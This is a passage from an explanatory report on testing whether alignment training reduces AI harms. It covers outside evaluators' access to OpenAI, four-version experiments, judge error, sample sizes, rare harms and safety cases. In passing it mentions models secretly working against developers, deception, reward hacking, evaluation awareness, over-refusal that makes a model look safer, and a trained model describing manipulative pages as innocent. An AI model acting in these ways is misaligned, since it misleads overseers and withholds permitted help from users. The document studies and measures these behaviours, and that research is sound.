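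The independent evaluator METR has had closer access. Several companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' unedited reasoning for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, then approved which non-public facts it could disclose. Anthropic has also commissioned METR to investigate Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, with wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

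In November 2026, OpenAI went a step further and agreed to let outsiders work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests bears most directly on the claim. The terms that Transluce has published are a mixture of independence and control:

| Matter | Terms for Transluce |
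|---|---|
| Access | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, with their raw reasoning; selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Further access | Transluce may ask, OpenAI decides, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused |
| Money | No payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace |
| Staff | OpenAI must approve each person |
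| Publication | Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |
| Full findings | The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives an unredacted version |

Some failures appear first in internal models, as OpenAI found with its model for long tasks. Because of the limit on internal models, Transluce could discover such a failure and be unable to tell the public about it.

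Apollo Research will send six people to OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

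Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but objects that it does not provide the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz also thinks that Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government.

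Transluce's six weeks run from early December 2026 into January 2027, so it has no findings yet. OpenAI's trait-training experiment relied partly on the company's own tests. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests for deception or reward hacking miss much of that behavior, the experiment's gains on those tests will be weaker evidence.

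## How to design a test of the claim

A direct test needs to compare the same model with and without the alignment step and count a specific harm in both versions. For example, it could measure how much less often shoppers meet a page that hides how to cancel when the model is aligned. Existing evidence doesn't make this comparison. OpenAI's replays compare one aligned release with the next, and the audit of generated shops had no pre-alignment rate for comparison.

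### A difference to measure

Let $\mathcal{U}$ stand for the requests that a stated group of users makes for a stated purpose, and let $s(y)$ be the severity of the named harm in output $y$, with 0 for none. The effect of the alignment step is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{U}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{with}}(y\mid x)}[s(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{without}}(y\mid x)}[s(y)]\Big]$$

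A negative $\Delta$ means the step reduces the harm. If every harmful output counts as 1, $\Delta$ is the change in the rate of harmful outputs.

A study should report both the rate of deception and its severity, because the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose 56 of 100 pages are deceptive before training, all in minor ways that judges give a severity score of 1. After training, only 46 are deceptive, but 16 of those offer no way to cancel, which judges score 5, while the other 30 still score 1. The rate has fallen by ten percentage points, but total severity has risen from 56 to 110.

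The choice of $\mathcal{U}$ determines which version of the claim the study tests. A study tests the ordinary-request claim with everyday requests and the pressure claim with prompts from people trying to defeat the training. To test the net-harm claim, researchers must also multiply each model version's average harm per use by the number of uses it attracts, including misuse.

### Four versions of one model

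A developer's "alignment" usually bundles several steps, so a comparison of the raw model with the finished one can't show which step made the difference. Four versions separate them:

1. The base model.
2. The base model after SFT.
3. The SFT model after general preference training.
4. The SFT model after safety-targeted training.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The effect of copying good examples |
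| 2 and 3 | The effect of learning what people like |
| 2 and 4 | The effect of training against named harms |
| 3 and 4 | The effect of asking about harm instead of general quality |

The SFT version is easy to leave out but very important. In Li and colleagues' study of four open models, most of the rise in stereotypical bias came from SFT. Without that version, the rise would have looked like an effect of preference training.

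For the last comparison, versions 3 and 4 should learn from the same pairs of outputs, and only the question put to the raters should change. One group picks the better output in each pair, and the other picks the less harmful one. If the two versions then differ, the labels are the cause, because the prompts, the outputs and the amount of training were the same.

Researchers should put a few worked examples in the base model's prompt to help it answer requests instead of continuing them, as OpenAI did for GPT-3 in the InstructGPT comparison.

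Each version also needs several training runs, because two runs of the same recipe can behave differently. Sampling thousands of outputs from one run doesn't measure that variation.

### Choosing harms and scores before training

A researcher who checks 20 unrelated harms after training, each at the 5% significance level, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change even if the training did nothing. Publishing the list of harms, the measures and the analysis plan in advance helps guard against this error.

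Without preregistration, readers of OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 might have seen only the most favorable of three $p$-values. The team registered its categories, scoring rule and statistical tests before the release, then improved its replay method and filed new forecasts before looking at the outcomes. After looking, it found a programming error that had made a rival method, OpenAI's tests on difficult prompts, seem weaker than it was. According to *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, the $p$-value for beating that rival was 0.135 with the first forecasts, 0.006 with the second and 0.047 after the correction. The team does not count 0.047 as confirmation, even though it is below 0.05, because it made the correction after seeing the results. Replay did not beat the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same ($p = 0.66$).

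Researchers should still look for harms that nobody listed. A harm they discover this way is a hypothesis for the next study.

Quality and safety need separate scores because a single average can hide a serious fault. The interface benchmark by Dong and colleagues averages five scores, which compare a layout's geometry, components, text, order and visual harmony with a reference. If the reference is a membership page with ten components and a model leaves out one of them, the cancel button, the component score falls only from 1 to about 0.95. If the reference itself has no cancel button, a perfect copy scores 100%. The benchmark was built to measure how closely a layout matches its reference, so it can't replace a safety test.

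### Judges and the errors they make

Judges should come from outside the training process, because the people or models that supplied the reward will miss the same harms again when they judge the result. Judges also should not know which version produced an output. Transluce's review of OpenAI's tests adds a further check by people OpenAI does not pay.

Outside judges usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but this may matter less than one would expect. When OpenAI replayed public conversations, its forecasts of the rate of misaligned behaviour were off by an average factor of 3.1 when the grader could not see the reasoning and 2.5 when it could. The difference was not statistically significant.

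Even independent judges make mistakes. If they catch a share $c$ of the harmful outputs and wrongly flag a share $f$ of the harmless ones, the rate they report is

$$c\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the true rate. A true fall of ten points then appears as a fall of $10 \times (c - f)$ points. With $c = 0.8$ and $f = 0.05$, the judges see 7.5 points, and the study needs about 1.8 times as many outputs to detect it.

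A catch rate that differs between versions is more dangerous. Suppose that half the outputs are harmful both before and after training and that judges never flag a harmless one. If judges catch 90% of the harmful outputs before training but only 80% afterwards because the new ones are more polished, the reported rate drops from 45% to 40% with no change in harm. Experts can guard against this by thoroughly examining a random sample of outputs from each version to estimate $c$ for each.

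### Capability and refusals

All four versions should start from the same base model, and versions 3 and 4 should use equal computing power. This rules out the largest differences in capability but not all of them, because training can add or remove factual knowledge. Asking each version plain factual questions about the same subject helps detect these differences. If the safety-trained version gives safer advice about medicines and also answers more questions about doses correctly, some of the improvement may come from greater knowledge. Testing each version at several training strengths is also worthwhile, because theory predicts that light training can reduce a harm that heavier training increases.

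A model can lower its count of harmful outputs just by answering fewer requests. Suppose version A refuses 50 of 1,000 requests and gives 50 harmful answers, while version B refuses 400 and gives 30. B looks much safer, but 5.3% of A's answers are harmful, compared with 5.0% of B's, so nearly all the improvement comes from refusing more requests. Some of B's refusals may be right. To measure how often it refuses needlessly, researchers need a matched set of harmless requests on the same subjects, where every refusal is needless. VentureBeat, a technology news site, similarly advises businesses to score refusals and usefulness together so that the trade-off is visible.

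### From the test to real use

If the test prompts resemble the training prompts, a model can pass by memorization. A stronger test covers whole subjects and whole kinds of harm that were left out of the training data, as in OpenAI's health-only experiment. Writing some tests after training has finished also helps. In September 2026, OpenAI amended its GPT-6 Astra report to identify which of its alignment tests it had built after training. Construct validity and evaluation awareness remain problems for any test. To address evaluation awareness, *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends, among other measures, making tests resemble real use.

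A model's failure rate on a safety test also doesn't measure how often it fails in real use. OpenAI builds its tests for disallowed content from cases that its existing models handled badly, runs them without the product's other safeguards, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. GPT-5.4 produced hateful content on 5.7% of the difficult prompts but in 0.039% of real replies, about 1/150 as often. The two rates can even move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, failures on difficult prompts about violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in real use fell from 0.035% to 0.020% of replies.

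The only check on such errors is to track what happens when people use the model, and this requires a comparison group. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than it changed when a new model arrived, though updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. Researchers who only compare results before and after a release could easily mistake this drift for an effect of training. They can avoid this by randomly assigning users to two versions during the same weeks. OpenAI ran such an A/B test for the GPT-4o update, but used it to learn what people liked. Researchers could use the same design to record whether people lost money, got wrong advice or came to rely on the model.

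Nobody should give a raw model to vulnerable people for an experiment, so tests in real use will have to compare two versions that are both fit for release. Researchers should agree in advance on a rule for stopping early. Tests of agents can begin with limited internal use, where OpenAI found the failures of its long-task model. Researchers can then use Sheahan's method of reading users' reactions to look for harms that are not on the list.

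### Harms and measures for each kind of output

The measures have to suit the type of output. OpenAI's public Model Spec Evals cover only text. They check how well models follow the company's published rules of behaviour. OpenAI tests images and agents internally by other means. The table gives a suggested starting point for each medium.

| Output | Main harms | Suitable measure | Who can judge | What automatic checks miss |
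|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Dangerous advice, flattery, abuse | Harmful replies per 100,000 typical requests, by severity | Experts in the subject, such as doctors; people whom the text describes | Confident errors, and harm that builds up over weeks |
| Images | Sexualised or violent pictures, stereotypes, fake photographs of real people | Share of unsafe pictures, and who appears across many pictures for one prompt | Trained moderators; people from the groups shown | Context, and whether a real person consented |
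| Video | The same harms, fake events, dangerous acts that look safe | Share of unsafe clips, judged from start to finish with sound | Moderators; people who know the event or activity | Harm that lies in the order of events or the soundtrack |
| Layouts | Deceptive designs, barriers for disabled users, blocked exits | Share of layouts with an agreed fault; share of people who complete a task | Interaction designers, disabled users, building inspectors | Missing information and misleading wording |
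| Agents | Break-ins, deleted data, false submissions | Harmful actions per task that offered a chance to do harm | Owners of the affected systems; security specialists with full logs | Steps that look normal one by one, and effects outside the logs |

An agent's rate of harmful actions depends as much on the number of tasks counted as on the number of harmful actions. For example, Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents had two very different rates depending on how many tasks were counted.

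### A layout experiment

Suppose a team wants to know whether training makes a model write fewer deceptive shop pages. The team starts from an open base model and produces the four versions. For version 3, designers choose the better page in each pair. For version 4, other designers look at the same pairs and choose the page less likely to mislead a shopper. The team then gives all four versions the same new requests for shop components.

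To plan the number of layouts, the team can borrow the 55.8% rate of deceptive designs from the CHI 2026 audit. It decides that a fall of ten points, to 45.8%, would be worth detecting. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power) and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if the true rates are equal. The standard formula for the number of layouts per version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

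where 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve for those two choices. With $p_1 = 0.558$ and $p_2 = 0.458$, the result is about 390 independent layouts per version.

The second study by Chen, Shen and colleagues was too small to settle which prompts reduce deception. With 72 components for each prompt, it had about a 23% chance of detecting a ten-point fall. The true fall would have had to be about 23 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. It found no significant difference, but this is weak evidence that the prompts do nothing.

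Three things raise the number of layouts needed per version above 390. The first is the number of comparisons. If the team plans three and divides the 5% significance level among them, it needs about 520 layouts per version, or 2,080 for all four.

Shared prompts matter more. Every banner in the audit was deceptive but hardly any search panel was, so two layouts from one prompt tell us less than two from different prompts. If each prompt yields $m$ layouts and $\rho$ is the correlation between layouts from the same prompt, the team must multiply its sample by

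$$1 + (m-1)\,\rho$$

With six layouts per prompt and $\rho = 0.3$, the multiplier is 2.5, so 390 layouts become 975. Generating more layouts from the same few prompts soon stops helping. With 15 prompts and $\rho = 0.3$, no number of layouts can give a more precise estimate of a version's overall rate than 50 independent layouts would. Giving every version the same prompts recovers some of the lost precision, because a difficult prompt then affects all of them. The simplest remedy is to write about 400 different prompts and generate one layout from each.

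Variation between training runs also reduces power. If the true rate varies between runs of the same recipe with a standard deviation of three percentage points, using one run per version lowers the power from 80% to about 44%, however carefully the judges work. Spreading the layouts over several runs recovers much of the lost power.

The audit uses the models' own explanations, but training also changes how a model explains itself. A trained version could learn to describe a manipulative page as innocent and get a lower count. Annotators should record one verdict after using the working page and a second after reading the explanation. If only the second verdict improves with training, the pages themselves probably haven't changed.

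Counting deceptive designs leaves out other ways for a page to fail people, so the team adds four checks:

- **Contrast.** A program compares the brightness of text and background. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines ask for a ratio of at least 4.5 to 1 for ordinary text. Pale grey (#CCCCCC) on white reaches only 1.6 to 1.
- **Target size.** The same guidelines ask for buttons of at least 24 by 24 pixels, with some exceptions. A program can measure this too.
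- **Visible warnings.** A program can confirm that the price and renewal terms appear before the button that commits the shopper. People then have to say, without looking back, what they agreed to pay.
- **Task completion.** Blind people with screen readers, people with low vision and people who can't use a mouse each try to cancel a membership. The team records who succeeds, how long it takes and what they buy by accident.

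For the last check, the pages must work, so the model has to write the interactive code that the audit left out. The team should also repeat the main test with commercial goals in the prompt, because those goals raised the rate in the audit, and a version that behaves well only without them would not help many shops.

### Harms too rare to see

The layout experiment works because deceptive designs are common. For a rare but grave harm, a test may find no failures at all, and the question becomes how much comfort to take from that. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

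$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after $n$ trials without a failure is about $3/n$. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. In a small user study where all 20 blind participants manage to cancel, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 14%.

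A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the team would then need roughly 470,000 trials. Showing that training has reduced a rare harm takes even more. Detecting a fall from two in 100,000 to one in 100,000 with 80% power requires about 2.4 million trials per version.

The rule of three assumes that judges recognise every failure. If they catch only half, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. OpenAI used a stricter calculation for unknown kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. It assumed that its search would notice a new kind only after ten examples, and it allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 sampled replies, it could rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 replies. The rule of three would have given a bound of one in 233,000, but only for a single known failure and a perfect detector.

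Testing only risky requests can eliminate most of the trials needed. Suppose a failure occurs only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of use. An overall rate of one in 100,000 then means one in 1,000 within those conversations, and about 3,000 trials there without a failure would rule out a rate that high. This depends on knowing where the failure can occur. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* proposes a more general version, which samples risky conversations more heavily and corrects the estimate for their true share.

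Random trials, however many, don't show how a model will respond to an attacker, who chooses the prompt most likely to work. OpenAI therefore keeps adversarial testing alongside replay. It also warns in its amended GPT-6 Astra report that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

A company deciding whether to release a model has to combine experiments, attacks and observations into one judgment. Engineers in other industries do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

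The four-version experiment can't fill this role alone, because it shows whether a model is safer than it was, and a release decision depends on whether it is safe enough. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accordingly lists comparative and causal arguments as separate types from arguments about risk. For the generated shop, the top claim might be that customers can cancel a membership without obstruction. Four smaller claims would support it:

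1. The trained model rarely writes an obstructive page, as the four-version experiment measured.
2. Checks before publication catch most of the remaining ones, as a trial on known faults measured.
3. Customers, including disabled customers, can complete a cancellation, as the user study measured.
4. The shop will notice and repair failures, because it follows up complaints and abandoned cancellations.

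The argument that combines the claims needs as much scrutiny as the evidence for each claim. Suppose 8% of the original model's pages have an obvious fault, which reviewers catch 95% of the time, and 2% have a subtle fault, which they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers then catch 80% of faulty pages overall, and 2% of all pages reach customers with a fault. If training removes every obvious fault, multiplying the remaining 2% by the old overall miss rate of 20% gives 0.4%. The correct figure is 1.6%, because only subtle faults remain and reviewers miss 80% of those. Testers therefore have to measure the reviewers' catch rate again on the trained model's mistakes.

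Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models, have published a template for a "cyber inability" argument, which holds that a model is safe to release because it can't do serious harm through cyberattacks. Feakins and colleagues criticise one step that goes directly from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting them. The criticism is fair, since a model's failure on a hacking test supports that claim only if the test covers the skills an attacker needs and the testers tried hard enough to draw them out. An inability argument also gives no evidence that alignment makes models safer, because if a model can't do the harm, its values aren't what prevented it.

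Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release. In their comparison, aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and test flights are only one part of the evidence. A good case would start before training, with choices about data and design, and continue until the developer retires the system. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision already made.

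Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to using safety cases at all. Feakins and colleagues report that he thinks safety cases have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. They reply that the purpose of a proper safety case is to gather evidence about risks throughout development. That answers the charge that safety cases neglect evidence, but a company that must argue for safety still has a reason to look harder for support than for problems. One remedy is to have an outside team write down, before the results arrive, which findings would defeat each claim. In the shop's case, one such finding might be that at least one in 20 customers who try to cancel gives up.
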